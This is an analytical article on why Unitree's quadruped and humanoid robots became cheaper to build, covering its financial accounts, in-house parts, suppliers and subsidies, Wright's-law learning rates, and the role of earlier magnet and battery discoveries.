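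Unitree offers two explanations. The first is that larger output, more standardised work and more practised workers reduced the labour and overhead needed for each robot, which would be a real improvement in efficiency. The second is that Unitree was selling many more humanoids, and parts make up a larger share of a humanoid's cost than of a quadruped's. That change in sales would raise the average share of cost that goes to parts even if nobody worked any faster.

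The accounts show that humanoids grew from 20 percent of production costs in 2024 to 47 percent in the first nine months of 2025. By a rough calculation, if the cost split for each type of product stayed the same, this shift could explain the whole change only if parts made up about 95 percent of a humanoid's cost and 67 percent of the cost of everything else. A humanoid would then need about 3,300 yuan of labour and overhead, less than the 4,000 or so for a quadruped, although it has more joints to assemble. That is hard to believe, so at least some of the gain in efficiency was probably real, though the figures do not show how much.

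Savings on labour and overhead still cannot explain all of the fall in the cost of quadrupeds. In 2022 quadrupeds accounted for 79 percent of Unitree's production costs, so the company-wide split should describe them fairly well. It implies that each quadruped included about 5,800 yuan of labour and overhead, while unit cost fell by about 10,200 yuan by 2025. Even if Unitree had eliminated labour and overhead, it would have had to save another 4,400 yuan per robot on parts.

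If the company-wide split for 2025 also applies to quadrupeds, parts account for about two-thirds of the saving. The contribution from parts would be larger if quadrupeds need relatively more labour than humanoids, as Unitree suggests. Some of that contribution may come from selling a higher proportion of small robots, which contain less material.

This is hard to reconcile with Unitree's own account, which credits better manufacturing processes with a large reduction in quadruped costs, and cheaper purchasing at higher volume with only "a certain" reduction. The company also says that the prices of its main supplies were generally stable. Perhaps its process improvements include changes that reduce spending on parts, such as a cheaper way of making a bracket or fewer rejected components. Unitree does not publish prices for individual parts, so outsiders cannot separate these effects.

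### What "in-house" means

Unitree's managers attribute much of the cost reduction to in-house development. Wang told investors at an online presentation in August 2026 that the company had lowered its purchasing and manufacturing costs by developing and producing core components itself, and that larger output had given it more bargaining power with suppliers (Zheng, 2026, *宇树科技IPO路演 募资近半投向“大脑”研发*, China Securities Journal). The same managers gave this account in the prospectus, so Wang's remarks do not independently confirm it.

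Unitree's in-house production consists mainly of designing, assembling and testing its motors, reducers and joint modules. It pays other firms for injection moulding, surface treatment, some machining, soldering components onto circuit boards, and winding the copper wire for its motors. This outsourced work cost 23.5 million yuan in 2025, or 3.5 percent of operating costs. That figure excludes parts, on which Unitree spent much more.

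Assembly is mostly manual, and contractors supply much of the labour. At the end of 2025 Unitree's machinery had a book value of only 11 million yuan, although the company sold more than 28,000 robots that year. The savings so far therefore have not come from heavily automated factories. Unitree says it has had little reason to buy large machines because its designs and methods are still changing quickly and suppliers can do much of the specialised work.

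Unitree designs its own joints, which lets it leave out features its robots do not need and avoid paying another company's margin on finished actuators. The saving on margin could be substantial, since Unitree's own gross margin on the components it sells separately, such as robot arms and LiDARs, was 60 percent in the first nine months of 2025. A robot maker that bought all its components at such margins would pay about two and a half times what they cost to produce.

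Unitree says its humanoids share some components with its quadrupeds, which helps to explain why the humanoids were cheap to build from early on. In 2024 it produced 545 humanoids and 7,240 quadrupeds, and the quadrupeds, at twelve joints each, needed roughly 87,000 actuators. A company making only humanoids would have ordered far fewer of each joint component and had no earlier product on which to find faults. Unitree does not say which components the robots share, so the saving cannot be calculated.

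### Unitree's technologies and plans

Unitree lists twelve core technologies in its prospectus. Sorting them by type gives some idea of whether materials research played a part.

| Technology | What it involves | Type |
|---|---|---|
| Integrated joint | Motor, reducer, electronics, sensors and cooling in one housing | Design |
| Compact body | Composite shell that doubles as the frame; parts that snap together | Design and choice of materials |
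| LiDAR | Smaller and cheaper sensor developed in-house | Design |
| Fall protection | Flexible shells, springs, rubber and airbags | Design and choice of materials |
| Automatic following | Antennas that locate a tag worn by a person | Design and software |
| Cooling | Shared fans, air channels and small water-based coolers | Design |
| Mapping | Height map of the ground from LiDAR data | Software |
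| Motion control | Movements learned by trial and error | Software |
| Reuse across products | Joints, batteries and programs common to several robots | Design |
| In-house core components | Own development and production of joint modules | Design and process |
| Impact-resistant reducer | Gears that share the load, with elastic rings | Design and choice of materials |
| AI model for humanoids | Understanding instructions and planning tasks | Software |

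Ten of these are in mass production, the reducer is in trial production, and the AI model is still in basic research. Three involve choosing suitable materials, but Unitree does not claim to have developed a new alloy, magnet, plastic or battery chemistry for any of them. The omission is evidence that it did not, because a company applying to Shanghai's technology-focused STAR Market has a strong incentive to advertise a scientific breakthrough. It is weaker evidence about suppliers, who may have improved the materials in their parts without Unitree's involvement.

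Snapping parts together instead of screwing them reduces the number of screws a robot needs and the time it takes to assemble. A load-bearing shell replaces a separate frame. Making the LiDAR in-house saves money on what is probably the Go2's most expensive part. None of these savings depends on building tens of thousands of robots, though the design work costs less per robot at that volume.

Unitree's plans for the money from its share sale support the same conclusion. About 48 percent of the planned investment is for AI models, 26 percent for research on the robot's body, 15 percent for a factory and 11 percent for new products. The body research covers more powerful motors, gears and drive electronics, lighter structural parts and better cooling. Some of it could include work on materials, particularly for the structural parts, but Unitree does not list materials as a separate project.

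The factory will have automated assembly lines. Automation can lower costs only to a limited extent, because labour and overhead were only about 20 percent of production costs in 2025. It could also reduce defects and make robots more consistent, but a much larger fall in cost would require cheaper parts or fewer of them.

These percentages apply to the original plan to raise 4.20 billion yuan. According to Zheng, the price Unitree set in August 2026 would raise 6.10 billion yuan before expenses. The plan does not show how the company will divide the extra money.

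### Rivals, suppliers and subsidies

If larger output and in-house design lowered Unitree's costs, rivals that produce less or do less of their own design should have higher costs. Their gross margins are lower, which is consistent with this, but margins also depend on prices, and these companies sell different products.

Deep Robotics, which is also in Hangzhou and whose main business is quadrupeds, is the closest comparison. In 2024 its gross margin was 39 percent, against 52 percent for Unitree's quadrupeds. In 2025 its revenue more than tripled to 337 million yuan and its margin rose to 53 percent, while Unitree's quadruped margin rose to 57 percent. The gap narrowed from 13 percentage points to 4. This fits the view that larger output lowers costs and suggests that little of Unitree's advantage in quadrupeds comes from a secret that others cannot match. A change in the models Deep Robotics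 sold could also have helped narrow the gap.

Higher revenue does not guarantee a higher margin, however. In 2025 UBTech had revenue of 2.00 billion yuan and Unitree 1.70 billion, but UBTech's gross margin was much lower. UBTech's products include humanoids, educational robots, lawnmowers and pool cleaners, so they may share fewer components. Leju's revenue grew almost fivefold between 2023 and 2025, while its margin fell from 50 to 41 percent as it moved from small educational robots to full-size humanoids. The number of similar parts a company orders probably matters most, and total revenue does not measure that.

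The local supply network is also part of the explanation. Each year Unitree names only some of its five largest suppliers. The four it named for 2022 were all in Shenzhen or neighbouring Dongguan, about 1,000 km from Unitree's base in Hangzhou. The three it named for 2024 were in Shanghai, Ningbo and elsewhere in Zhejiang, Unitree's home province. That looks like a move towards nearby suppliers, although the sample is tiny. The five largest provided only 23 percent of purchases in 2025, so Unitree does not depend heavily on any one of them and can make them compete for its orders.

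A dense network of workshops also helped Unitree expand quickly with little machinery, because it can order custom parts from existing factories instead of building its own. The parts for the Berkeley humanoid cost 25 percent less in China than in the United States, which gives a rough idea of how much a manufacturer saves by buying parts there. Those are prices for small orders, and the difference could be larger or smaller for a mass producer.

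Low wages at Unitree itself explain much less. Direct labour was 8 percent of production costs in the first nine months of 2025, so paying assembly workers three times as much would have raised those costs by about 16 percent. The whole company spent 2.7 million yuan on electricity in 2025, or 0.4 percent of operating costs. Cheap labour and power may matter more at the suppliers, where they lower the prices of the parts Unitree buys.

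The supply network cannot explain why Unitree does better than its Chinese rivals, because they have access to it too. Deep Robotics is in the same city as Unitree, while UBTech, Dobot and Leju are in Shenzhen, the other main source of Unitree's named suppliers. The network better explains the gap between Chinese and foreign manufacturers.

Direct subsidies to Unitree are small. The company recorded 17.7 million yuan of government grants as income in 2025, or about 630 yuan for each robot it sold. Refunds of value-added tax on software added another 10.7 million yuan. Unitree records both as other income and does not subtract them from production costs, so they did not cause the fall in unit cost, though they help the company afford low prices.

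Tax relief is worth more, at 75.9 million yuan in the first nine months of 2025, including those refunds. That was 44 percent of pre-tax profit, but a large accounting charge for employee shares had made the profit unusually low. Without that charge, the proportion would have been about 15 percent. Most of this relief lowers the tax on profits and doesn't change the cost of building a robot.

Public money could still have lowered unit cost through suppliers. If a city helps pay for a gear maker's factory, the gear maker can charge Unitree less. It may also be able to charge less if it finds a better steel. Unitree records only a cheaper gear in both cases, so the role of materials has to be judged from the history of the parts.

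## How much does each doubling of output save?

In 1936 the aircraft engineer Theodore Wright proposed that the cost of building an aeroplane falls by a fixed percentage each time the total number built doubles. Forecasters now apply this rule, known as Wright's law, to products such as transistors and solar panels, and some use it to predict what robots will cost. Unitree's accounts suggest a saving of about 15 percent per doubling for quadrupeds. It is much harder to establish how much of that saving the growth in output caused.

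### Wright's law

Wright's law relates unit cost to cumulative output, meaning all units made up to a given date:

unit cost = a × (cumulative output)^(−b)

Here a is the cost of the first unit and b measures how quickly cost falls. Doubling cumulative output multiplies unit cost by 2^(−b), whatever the starting point. The percentage saved at each doubling is the learning rate:

learning rate = 1 − 2^(−b)

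If b is 0.32, for example, the learning rate is 20 percent. Doubling total output from 1,000 robots to 2,000 saves the same percentage as doubling it from one million to two million, so costs can fall quickly while a product is new and total output is small.

*Historical Costs of Coal-Fired Electricity and Implications for the Future* (2010) distinguishes Wright's law from the experience curve, which is a plot of cost against cumulative output, whatever its shape. Ford's Model T followed Wright's law quite well, but Unitree's quadrupeds follow it only loosely.

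### Unitree's quadrupeds

Unitree's sales figures start in 2022. Cumulative sales since then were 2,403 quadrupeds at the end of 2022, 5,524 a year later, 12,660 at the end of 2024 and 30,606 in September 2025. That is a 12.7-fold increase from the first total to the last, or 3.67 doublings. Unit cost fell 46 percent over the same period, so the experience-curve exponent is b = −ln 0.54 / ln 12.7 = 0.24, and the learning rate is 1 − 2^(−0.24), or about 15 percent.

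The saving per doubling rose from 3 percent between 2022 and 2023 to 23 percent in 2024, the Go2's first full year on sale, then fell to 18 percent. The average may therefore largely reflect the arrival of that one model.

The result also depends on several choices:

| Assumption | Learning rate |
|---|---|
| Totals at the end of each period, 2022 to September 2025 | 15% |
| Totals at the middle of each period | 14% |
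| End-of-period totals, with the full-year 2025 cost | 13% |
| 1,000 quadrupeds sold before 2022 | 17% |
| 5,000 sold before 2022 | 24% |
| 5,000 sold before 2022, with the full-year 2025 cost | 19% |

Mid-period totals arguably match the accounts better, because a year's average cost covers robots built throughout that year, but using them makes little difference. Sales before 2022 matter much more. Unitree had already released the Laikago, AlienGo and A1 by 2020, according to Gasgoo's *Unitree Wins IPO Approval as Robot Makers Face Tougher Profit Challenges*. If it had sold 5,000 robots by the start of 2022, the later growth would amount to only 2.3 doublings, and each doubling would have saved more. The 5,000 is an illustrative round number equal to about two years of sales at the 2022 rate, so the real number may well be lower.

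Using sales in place of output introduces only a small error, because Unitree sold nearly all the quadrupeds it made in 2024. The annual figures also agree with the total of more than 33,000 quadrupeds for 2023 to 2025 in *宇树科技73天过会 人形机器人第一股将至* (张, 2026).

Product mix is a bigger problem. According to Unitree's May prospectus, industrial models such as the B2 made up a growing share of quadruped revenue. These robots are larger and cost more to build, so the average may understate how quickly individual models became cheaper. But product mix also helped lower the average price, which suggests that Unitree sold relatively more small robots. The accounts do not show which effect was larger.

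### Why the humanoid figure is so low

The same calculation for humanoids gives a learning rate of less than 2 percent. Cumulative sales rose from 5 to 3,966 between 2023 and September 2025, or 9.6 doublings, while unit cost fell by only 15 percent.

Most of those doublings are poor evidence of how much scale saves. Growth from 5 robots to 415 accounts for more than six of them, but average cost rose over that period, and the robots changed from the H1 to mostly the smaller G1. From 2024 onwards, the learning rate (the fall in average cost with each doubling) is about 8 percent.

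Even that figure is probably based on the wrong count, because the humanoids share some components with quadrupeds that Unitree was already making in volume. The total number of quadruped joints sold since 2022 grew about 2.4-fold, or 1.3 doublings, between the end of 2024 and September 2025. Humanoid unit cost fell 24 percent between the two periods. That is about 20 percent per doubling of quadruped joints, though including the humanoids' own joints would lower it a little. This estimate is no more reliable, because the extent of the sharing is unknown, but it shows how much the answer depends on what is counted.

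Prices would give a misleading answer too, because a falling margin can look like faster learning. Calculated from average prices, the learning rate would be 9 percent for quadrupeds and 13 percent for humanoids since 2024. The humanoid rate is higher because Unitree was giving up part of an unusually high margin, not because humanoids were improving faster. This continued into 2026. 虎嗅网's *同样卖超10亿元，优必选和宇树的财务曲线为何反着来？* (2026) reports that Unitree's overall gross margin fell 4.2 percentage points in the first half of the year, to 56 percent. Each yuan of production cost therefore brought in about 10 percent less revenue than a year earlier, because of lower prices, a different product mix or both.

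### Does volume cause the saving?

Even a perfect fit to Wright's law would not prove that making more robots makes them cheaper. In *Can stimulating demand drive costs down?*, Lafond, Greenwald and Farmer (2020) explain why. Lower costs can cause higher output, because they lead to lower prices, which attract more buyers. Costs also fall for reasons unrelated to a product's own output, such as progress in other industries. Even if the calculation includes time to account for such progress, its effect is nearly impossible to separate from that of output, because cumulative output usually grows at a fairly steady percentage rate, so its logarithm rises almost in a straight line with time.

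A model by the economist William Nordhaus, which Lafond and colleagues use, shows how large the error can be. In the model, unit cost depends on both cumulative output Z and time t:

unit cost = c₀ × Z^(−b) × e^(−αt)

Here α is the rate at which cost would fall without any experience. Demand grows at a rate d for reasons unrelated to price, and rises by a further ε percent for each 1 percent fall in price. Price equals unit cost. Someone who plots cost against cumulative output and ignores time will measure

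apparent b = (α + b × d) / (d + ε × α)

The apparent b is above zero even if the true b is zero. Suppose outside progress cuts the cost of a robot by 20 percent a year (α = 0.22), demand would grow 65 percent a year at constant prices (d = 0.5), and each 1 percent price cut raises demand by 2 percent (ε = 2). Output then grows about 2.6-fold a year and the apparent b is 0.23, which gives a learning rate of 15 percent. These numbers are invented, but they come close to reproducing Unitree's quadruped record without the company learning anything from building robots.

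That extreme is unlikely, given the known savings from larger orders and shared fixed costs. But Unitree's figures alone cannot rule it out, and judging how much output matters requires data from more industries.

### Sixty-two technologies

Nagy, Farmer and colleagues (2013), in *Statistical Basis for Predicting Technological Progress*, compared Wright's law with several rival formulas, using 10 to 39 years of cost and output data for each of 62 technologies. The main rival was a general form of Moore's law, in which cost falls by a fixed percentage each year however much a company makes. Another formula used only annual output, to represent economies of scale. For a series of past dates, the team fitted each formula to the data before that date, forecast later costs and measured the errors.

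Wright's law gave the best forecasts, but Moore's law was close behind because output grew roughly exponentially in almost every case. If cost falls and output grows steadily over time, cost also falls steadily with each doubling of output, so both laws fit. A later test, *How well do experience curves predict technological progress?* (2017), also found that Wright's law did only slightly better. When a forecast from one law was far off, the forecast from the other was usually off in the same direction by a similar amount.

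Unitree's quadrupeds have the same problem, because their cumulative total since 2022 grew by similar factors in each period: 2.3-fold in 2023, 2.3-fold in 2024 and 2.4-fold in the first nine months of 2025. A price drop of 20 percent a year fits the record about as well as a drop of 15 percent per doubling. The two rules would give different forecasts if output suddenly grew much faster or slower. Under Wright's law, a surge in production would make robots cheap sooner, while under Moore's law it would make no difference.

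Short-range forecasts based on annual output alone were worse than those based on cumulative output. Nagy and colleagues take this as a sign that companies learn from experience as well as benefiting from larger factories. But the gap was modest, so they also think economies of scale are important.

Their forecast for household solar power shows how uncertain such predictions are. Using data through 2009, they predicted 6 cents per kilowatt-hour in 2020, with a typical error range of 3 to 12 cents, and 2 cents in 2030, with a range of 0.4 to 11 cents. They had 33 years of solar data, while Unitree's accounts provide four data points.

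### The wartime experiment

The Second World War provides a better test of whether higher output lowers costs. American weapons orders depended mainly on battlefield needs rather than price, so lower costs had little influence on demand. Production also rose sharply and then fell, which makes it easier to separate the effect of experience from the effect of time.

Monthly production of Ford's M-20 armoured car peaked at 400 in September 1943 and had dropped sharply by the following spring, but the labour needed per vehicle kept falling. If the savings had come only from running a busy factory, they should have reversed when production slowed.

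Lafond and colleagues assembled three sets of wartime data and estimated the effects of experience and time together. The table gives their estimates of b, converted into learning rates.

| Wartime data | Learning rate if time is ignored | Learning rate allowing for time | Share of the cost fall explained by time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Labour per unit, 152 series for aircraft, ships and vehicles | 16% | 14% | 33% |
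| Unit cost of 523 military products | 7% | 4% | 60% |
| Contract prices in seven branches of the War Department | 12% | 7% | 54% |

*Can Stimulating Demand Drive Costs Down?* (Lafond, Greenwald and Farmer, 2022) concludes, as did an earlier version, that experience and outside progress contributed roughly equally to falling costs. Output in a given month had almost no separate effect.

The contract-price result is the weakest of the three, since the effect of experience disappears if each branch has its own time trend. Like the Unitree result, it also depends on how much earlier output is assumed. The researchers estimated factories' prewar output of each type of product, and found that other assumptions often gave time a larger role. They judged that time could not plausibly explain more than about 70 percent of the savings.

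Other wartime studies reached different conclusions. Lafond and colleagues cite a study of Boeing's B-17 bomber plant in Seattle in which productivity stopped improving once production slowed. Another study, of Liberty cargo ships, credited much of the apparent learning to investment in equipment. Lafond and colleagues cannot use their own data to separate the effect of practice on the factory floor from that of research or new machinery when these grow along with experience.

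Another difference is that wartime factories mostly made fixed weapon designs in large numbers, while Unitree keeps replacing its robot models. A new design can make some of a worker's experience useless, or it can save more money than years of practice would.

If the wartime split of about half and half applied to Unitree's quadrupeds, experience would cut costs by about 8 percent per doubling of output, and outside progress would cut them by about another 10 percent each year. This is only an analogy, but it suggests how much the 15 percent figure could overstate the effect of output. Outside progress would include cheaper drone motors, chips and sensors, and could include better materials in purchased parts. A learning rate combines all these savings, so it cannot be used to isolate the part that came from a materials discovery.

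### Todd's projection

In *How quickly could robots scale up?*, Benjamin Todd, a co-founder of the careers organisation 80,000 Hours, estimates the future cost of humanoids using a learning rate, the percentage saved with each doubling of output. He starts from robots that cost about $100,000 each, with perhaps 10,000 made a year. He assumes a learning rate of 20 percent, the rate he gives for solar power, and notes that estimates for other industries range from 5 to 40 percent. After ten doublings, output would be about a thousand times higher and a robot would cost $100,000 × 0.8¹⁰, or roughly $10,000.

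Todd counts doublings of annual output, while Wright's law uses cumulative output. If production grows at a steady rate, both rise by about the same factor, so the choice of measure hardly changes the result.

Todd's 20 percent figure is within the range for Unitree's quadrupeds, though above the central estimate. His starting cost is more doubtful. Unitree's humanoids cost an average of about $9,000 to build in 2025, when the company had sold fewer than 6,000 in total. By that measure, robots reached the $10,000 Todd expected after ten doublings when those doublings had barely begun.

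But Todd has in mind an 80 kg machine that can do human jobs, while Unitree's best-selling humanoid is the 35 kg G1. UBTech's full-size humanoids are a closer match. 定焦One's *优必选，追上了宇树？* (2026) reports that UBTech sold 921 of them in the first half of 2026 for 590 million yuan, at a gross margin of 66.8 percent. If all that revenue came from the robots themselves, the average price was about 640,000 yuan ($94,000) and the average cost about 213,000 yuan ($31,000). Todd's starting figure therefore looks like a reasonable price for a full-size humanoid, but about three times too high as a production cost. Starting from $31,000, it would take five doublings of output, each cutting the cost by 20 percent, to reach about $10,000.

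Small changes in the learning rate add up over ten doublings:

| Learning rate | Starting from $100,000 | Starting from $31,000 | Starting from $9,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8% | $43,400 | $13,500 | $3,900 |
| 13% | $24,800 | $7,700 | $2,200 |
| 15% | $19,700 | $6,100 | $1,800 |
| 20% | $10,700 | $3,300 | $970 |
| 24% | $6,400 | $2,000 | $580 |

If each doubling saved 5 or 40 percent, the ends of Todd's range, his $100,000 robot would eventually cost about $60,000 or $600, respectively. The saving per doubling may also change over time. *From Sputnik to Starship*, a study of rocket launches, found that costs followed Wright's law very closely overall, but the saving per doubling increased after about 2010. A forecast fitted to earlier data would have predicted too slow a fall in costs.

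The Goldman Sachs forecast is much more cautious, with the average humanoid price roughly halving between 2025 and 2035. With constant margins and a 15 percent learning rate, halving the price would take just over four doublings of cumulative output. Unitree's cumulative humanoid output doubled 3.8 times in 2025 alone.

Unitree's average humanoid price that year was about $24,000, already close to the bank's forecast of $21,300 for 2035. UBTech's average in early 2026 was more than twice the bank's $41,800 for 2025. Prices of small humanoids seem to be falling faster than the bank forecast. It is too early to tell for full-size machines, and the worldwide average could stay high simply because buyers move to larger and more capable robots.

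### The floor under the cost

Wright's law has no lower limit. According to the formula, enough doublings will make a robot cost less than the metal inside it. A more realistic version separates the part of the cost that experience can reduce from a floor, f, that it cannot:

unit cost after n doublings = f + (c₀ − f) × (1 − learning rate)^n

Here c₀ is the cost today. Coal-fired electricity, for example, has a cost floor because a power company can learn to build cheaper plants but must still buy coal for every unit of electricity. Nagy and colleagues did not expect the cost of coal power to fall, although they forecast a steep decline for solar.

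Raw materials make up a small part of a robot's cost. Suppose the metals, plastics, magnets and battery materials in a 35 kg humanoid cost an average of $10 per kilogram, several times the price of aluminium, to allow for copper and rare-earth magnets. They would total $350, or about 4 percent of Unitree's average building cost. Energy costs even less. Smelting a kilogram of aluminium takes roughly 14 kilowatt-hours, so the electricity for a robot made entirely of aluminium would cost about $50 at 10 cents per kilowatt-hour.

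With a $350 floor for raw materials and a 20 percent learning rate, a $9,000 robot would cost about $1,280 after ten doublings of output, compared with $970 without the floor. Raw materials therefore have little effect on the forecast until the robot is very cheap.

Parts that factories already make in huge numbers set a higher floor. McKinsey estimates that batteries and computing make up roughly a fifth of a humanoid's parts bill. Doubling the number of robots hardly increases the world's total output of batteries or chips, so it should do little to lower their cost. If $1,800 of the $9,000 stayed fixed, ten doublings would bring the robot down to only about $2,600. These parts will probably get cheaper too, but mainly because of demand from cars, phones and data centres.

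Todd estimates the lower limit on cost by comparing robots with cars. He puts the cost of making a car at around $10,000 and assumes that a humanoid uses about a tenth as much material, which suggests an eventual cost of $1,000. He then doubles this to $2,000 in case the parts for fine movement remain hard to make. But he gives weights of 80 kg for a robot and 1,500 kg for a car, a ratio closer to one-twentieth.

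A car at that cost comes to about $7 per kilogram, while a 35 kg humanoid that costs $9,000 to build comes to about $260. The gap suggests that robots could become much cheaper to manufacture, but they may never cost as little per kilogram as cars, because a humanoid is packed with motors, gears and electronics, while much of a car's weight is in large steel parts.

Wang Xingxing's eventual price of 3,000 to 4,000 yuan, or around $500, would be close to the assumed raw-material cost of a 35 kg robot. If each doubling of output cut costs by 20 percent, with no floor, Unitree would need about 13 more doublings, or a total of roughly 40 million humanoids, just to bring its average building cost down to that price. At 15 percent per doubling, it would need to build more than a billion. A much smaller robot could reach that price sooner because it needs less of everything.

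The floor can also rise. In the wartime data, contract prices rose for clothing and other common goods but fell for most weapons. Nagy and colleagues note that solar costs rose for a few years before their study, partly because materials had become more expensive. If robot makers ever need a large share of the world's magnets or copper, their orders could push up the price.

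## What do today's cheap robots owe to earlier materials discoveries?

The magnets in a small quadruped's motors and the cells in its battery were not on sale in 1980. Robot makers now buy both ready-made from factories that mostly supply much larger industries, but those factories could scale up production only after someone had discovered the materials. The best argument against crediting cheap robots entirely to scale is that without one new magnet and one new battery chemistry, small electric walking robots would be heavy, expensive or both.

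The argument is right about the last forty years, but it explains very little of the price fall since 2020, because both discoveries were decades old by then.

### The neodymium magnet

Before the 1980s, the strongest permanent magnet was a compound of cobalt and the rare-earth metal samarium that dated from 1969, according to ASM International (2023), a society of materials engineers. It was also expensive. In 1975, the Japanese researcher Masato Sagawa was trying to make the samarium-cobalt magnet mechanically stronger when he began to wonder why iron magnets lost their magnetisation so easily. Iron is abundant and more magnetic than cobalt, so an iron magnet that kept its magnetisation would be more powerful and cheaper.

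Sagawa succeeded in 1982 by combining iron with neodymium, another rare earth, and a little boron. John Croat of General Motors independently found the same compound. The two men surprised each other by announcing their results at the same Pittsburgh conference in 1983, according to LAB3M's *The Magnet That Made the Modern World* (2022). Sagawa made his magnets by pressing and baking powder, while Croat cooled the molten alloy very quickly. Croat's method later led to thin ring magnets that, ASM International notes, manufacturers now use in high-end servo motors. Sagawa's company was mass-producing its version within three years, according to Kobe University's *SAGAWA Masato* (2025).

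A stronger magnet allows a smaller motor because the magnetic field pushes on the current in the coils. The torque is roughly

torque = 2π × r² × L × B × A

where r is the radius of the gap between magnets and coils, L the length of the motor, B the magnetic field in the gap, and A the current flowing past each metre of the gap's circumference. If the field is three times as strong, the same current produces three times the torque.

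The usual cheap alternative is ferrite, the dark ceramic found in fridge magnets and many small motors. A typical ferrite magnet has a remanence (the field it retains on its own) of about 0.4 tesla, compared with about 1.3 tesla for a common neodymium magnet. With magnets 3 mm thick and a gap of 0.5 mm, about 86 percent of the field remains across the gap, or 1.1 tesla for neodymium and 0.34 for ferrite. The ferrite motor therefore produces less than a third of the neodymium motor's torque.

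A designer could recover the lost torque in several ways, all of them bad for a leg:

| Change to the ferrite motor | Consequence |
|---|---|
| Make it 3.25 times as long | About 3.25 times the weight |
| Make it 1.8 times as wide | A Go2 motor would grow from 96 to 173 mm across, and its rotor would have about six times the inertia |
| Use 3.25 times the current | About ten times the heat in the coils |
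| Raise the gear ratio from 6 to 20 | About ten times the effective rotor inertia at the joint |

The last row matters most because MIT's cheap leg joint relies on low gearing. A designer using ferrite magnets would need either higher gearing or far heavier motors. Some ferrite motors partly compensate by concentrating the field of several magnets in one place, but they are bulkier.

Samarium-cobalt was another alternative besides ferrite. It has a remanence of about 1.1 tesla, so a motor that used it would lose only around 15 percent of its torque. Engineers could have built a similar leg with 1970s magnets if they had been willing to pay for them. The discovery of neodymium magnets mattered to robots mostly because it made strong magnets affordable. ETHW's *John J. Croat* notes that iron is the most abundant magnetic element in the Earth's crust, and neodymium the most abundant magnetic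 rare earth.

When the engineering body IEEE (2022) awarded Sagawa and Croat a medal, it listed high-torque servomotors for robots and flying devices among the results of their work. The drone motors that Katz adapted for his cheap actuator belong to the same family.

### Lithium-ion cells

A walking robot has to carry its own energy, and every kilogram of battery increases the energy the robot needs. BigDog avoided the problem with a petrol engine, which was too noisy for most indoor uses. An electric robot needs a battery that stores a lot of energy per kilogram.

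Suppose a small quadruped weighs 13.5 kg without its battery and needs 20 watt-hours per kilogram of total weight to walk for an hour and a half. The table uses typical figures for three kinds of battery.

| Battery | Watt-hours per kilogram | Battery weight | Total weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lead-acid | 35 | 18 kg | 31.5 kg |
| Nickel-metal hydride | 80 | 4.5 kg | 18 kg |
| Lithium-ion | 200 | 1.5 kg | 15 kg |

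A lead-acid battery would make up more than half of the robot's weight. The table understates the disadvantage of the older chemistries, because it assumes that the same motors and frame could carry the heavier packs. Nickel-metal hydride looks workable for a short walk, but it would leave less weight for sensors and a computer.

Lithium-ion cells kept improving after they went on sale in 1991. Ziegler, Song and Trancik (2021), in *Determinants of lithium-ion battery technology cost decline*, collected data on the 18650, a standard cylindrical cell slightly larger than an AA battery. Their figures imply that a high-energy version stored about 5.3 watt-hours in the late 1990s and 10.9 in the early 2010s. They also found that the price per kilowatt-hour had fallen by about 97 percent since 1991.

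The standard source for more recent prices is the annual survey by the research firm BloombergNEF, which covers complete battery packs, mostly for vehicles and electricity storage. McKerracher's *New Record Lows for Battery Prices* gives a fall from $1,474 per kilowatt-hour in 2010 to $108 in 2025. In the 2026 survey, the average rose 5 percent to $117, only the second annual increase since the series began. Kothari's *EV And Energy Storage Battery Prices Shot Up For The First Time* reports averages of $88 in China and $104 for electric-car packs worldwide. Even after the rise, the overall average was 92 percent below its 2010 level in real terms, according to EconoTimes' *Lithium-Ion Battery Pack Costs Rise 5% to $117 per Kilowatt-Hour in 2026* (2026).

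These large percentages amount to little money in a small robot. At $117 per kilowatt-hour, the 300 watt-hours in the example above cost $35. At the 2010 price they would have cost about $440, but that price is misleading here because it was for electric-car packs when the industry hardly existed. Ziegler and colleagues put the average price of cylindrical cells, then common in laptops, at about $260 per kilowatt-hour between 2010 and 2015, so a robot maker could have bought 300 watt-hours of them for about $80. A finished robot pack costs more than its cells because it also needs a casing and protective electronics, and makers order it in small numbers.

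For robots, the battery's weight probably mattered more than its price. A lighter pack also saves money by allowing smaller motors and a lighter frame.

### Dividing a cost fall among its causes

Working out what share of a price fall a discovery caused is harder than showing that the discovery was useful. Learning rates cannot separate the causes, but Jessika Trancik's group at MIT has developed a method that can and has applied it to batteries and solar panels.

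The method starts with an equation that calculates a product's cost from quantities such as the amount of each material, its price, the proportion of usable output and the size of the factory. The researchers fill in the equation for two dates and work out how much each quantity contributed to the change in cost. Simple subtraction can't separate these contributions because the quantities multiply one another. If a product needs half as much of a material and the material's price also halves, the amount spent on it falls by three-quarters, and neither change alone accounts for that. The method uses logarithms to divide the credit, which here gives each change half.

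For each part of the cost, the contribution of one quantity is

contribution = C̃ × ln(factor by which the quantity changed that part of the cost)

C̃ is a kind of average of that part of the cost at the two dates, calculated by dividing the difference between the two costs by the difference between their logarithms. With this average, the contributions add up exactly to the total change.

*Evaluating the causes of cost reduction in photovoltaic modules* (Kavlak, McNerney and Trancik, 2018) divides the cost of a solar module into silicon, other materials, and costs that depend on factory size. From 1980 to 2001, these averaged $3.48, $3.91 and $4.94 per watt, or $12.33 in total. Over that period the efficiency of a typical module rose from 8 to 13 percent, a factor of 1.625, so each watt needed proportionally less of everything. Multiplying $12.33 by ln 1.625 (0.486) shows that higher efficiency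 accounts for about $6 of the total fall of $25 per watt, or 24 percent.

The last step relies more on judgement. The researchers assign each change to research, economies of scale or learning by doing. They count anything that needed a laboratory or an experimental production line as research, and only small improvements from routine production as learning by doing.

| | Lithium-ion cells, late 1990s to early 2010s | Solar modules, 1980 to 2012 |
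|---|---|---|
| Cost at start and end | $810 to $210 per kWh | $29.07 to $1.08 per watt |
| Research | 54% | 59% |
| Economies of scale | 30% | 22% |
| Learning by doing | 2% | 7% |
| Other | 14% | 12% |

Ziegler and colleagues attribute more than 90 percent of the research-driven fall in battery costs to chemistry and materials science, which therefore account for about half of the total fall. This strongly supports the view that materials matter. Robot makers who use cheap cells benefit from decades of laboratory work as well as from large factories.

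However, "chemistry and materials science" includes better ways of processing known substances as well as new materials in the sense used here. The cost fell mainly because a cell of the same size came to hold more charge. The active material in the positive electrode stored nearly 30 percent more charge per gram, and manufacturers fitted about 40 percent more of it into the cell, partly by making the foils and separators thinner. Only the first improvement depends on a better substance, and it accounts for a little under half of the gain in capacity.

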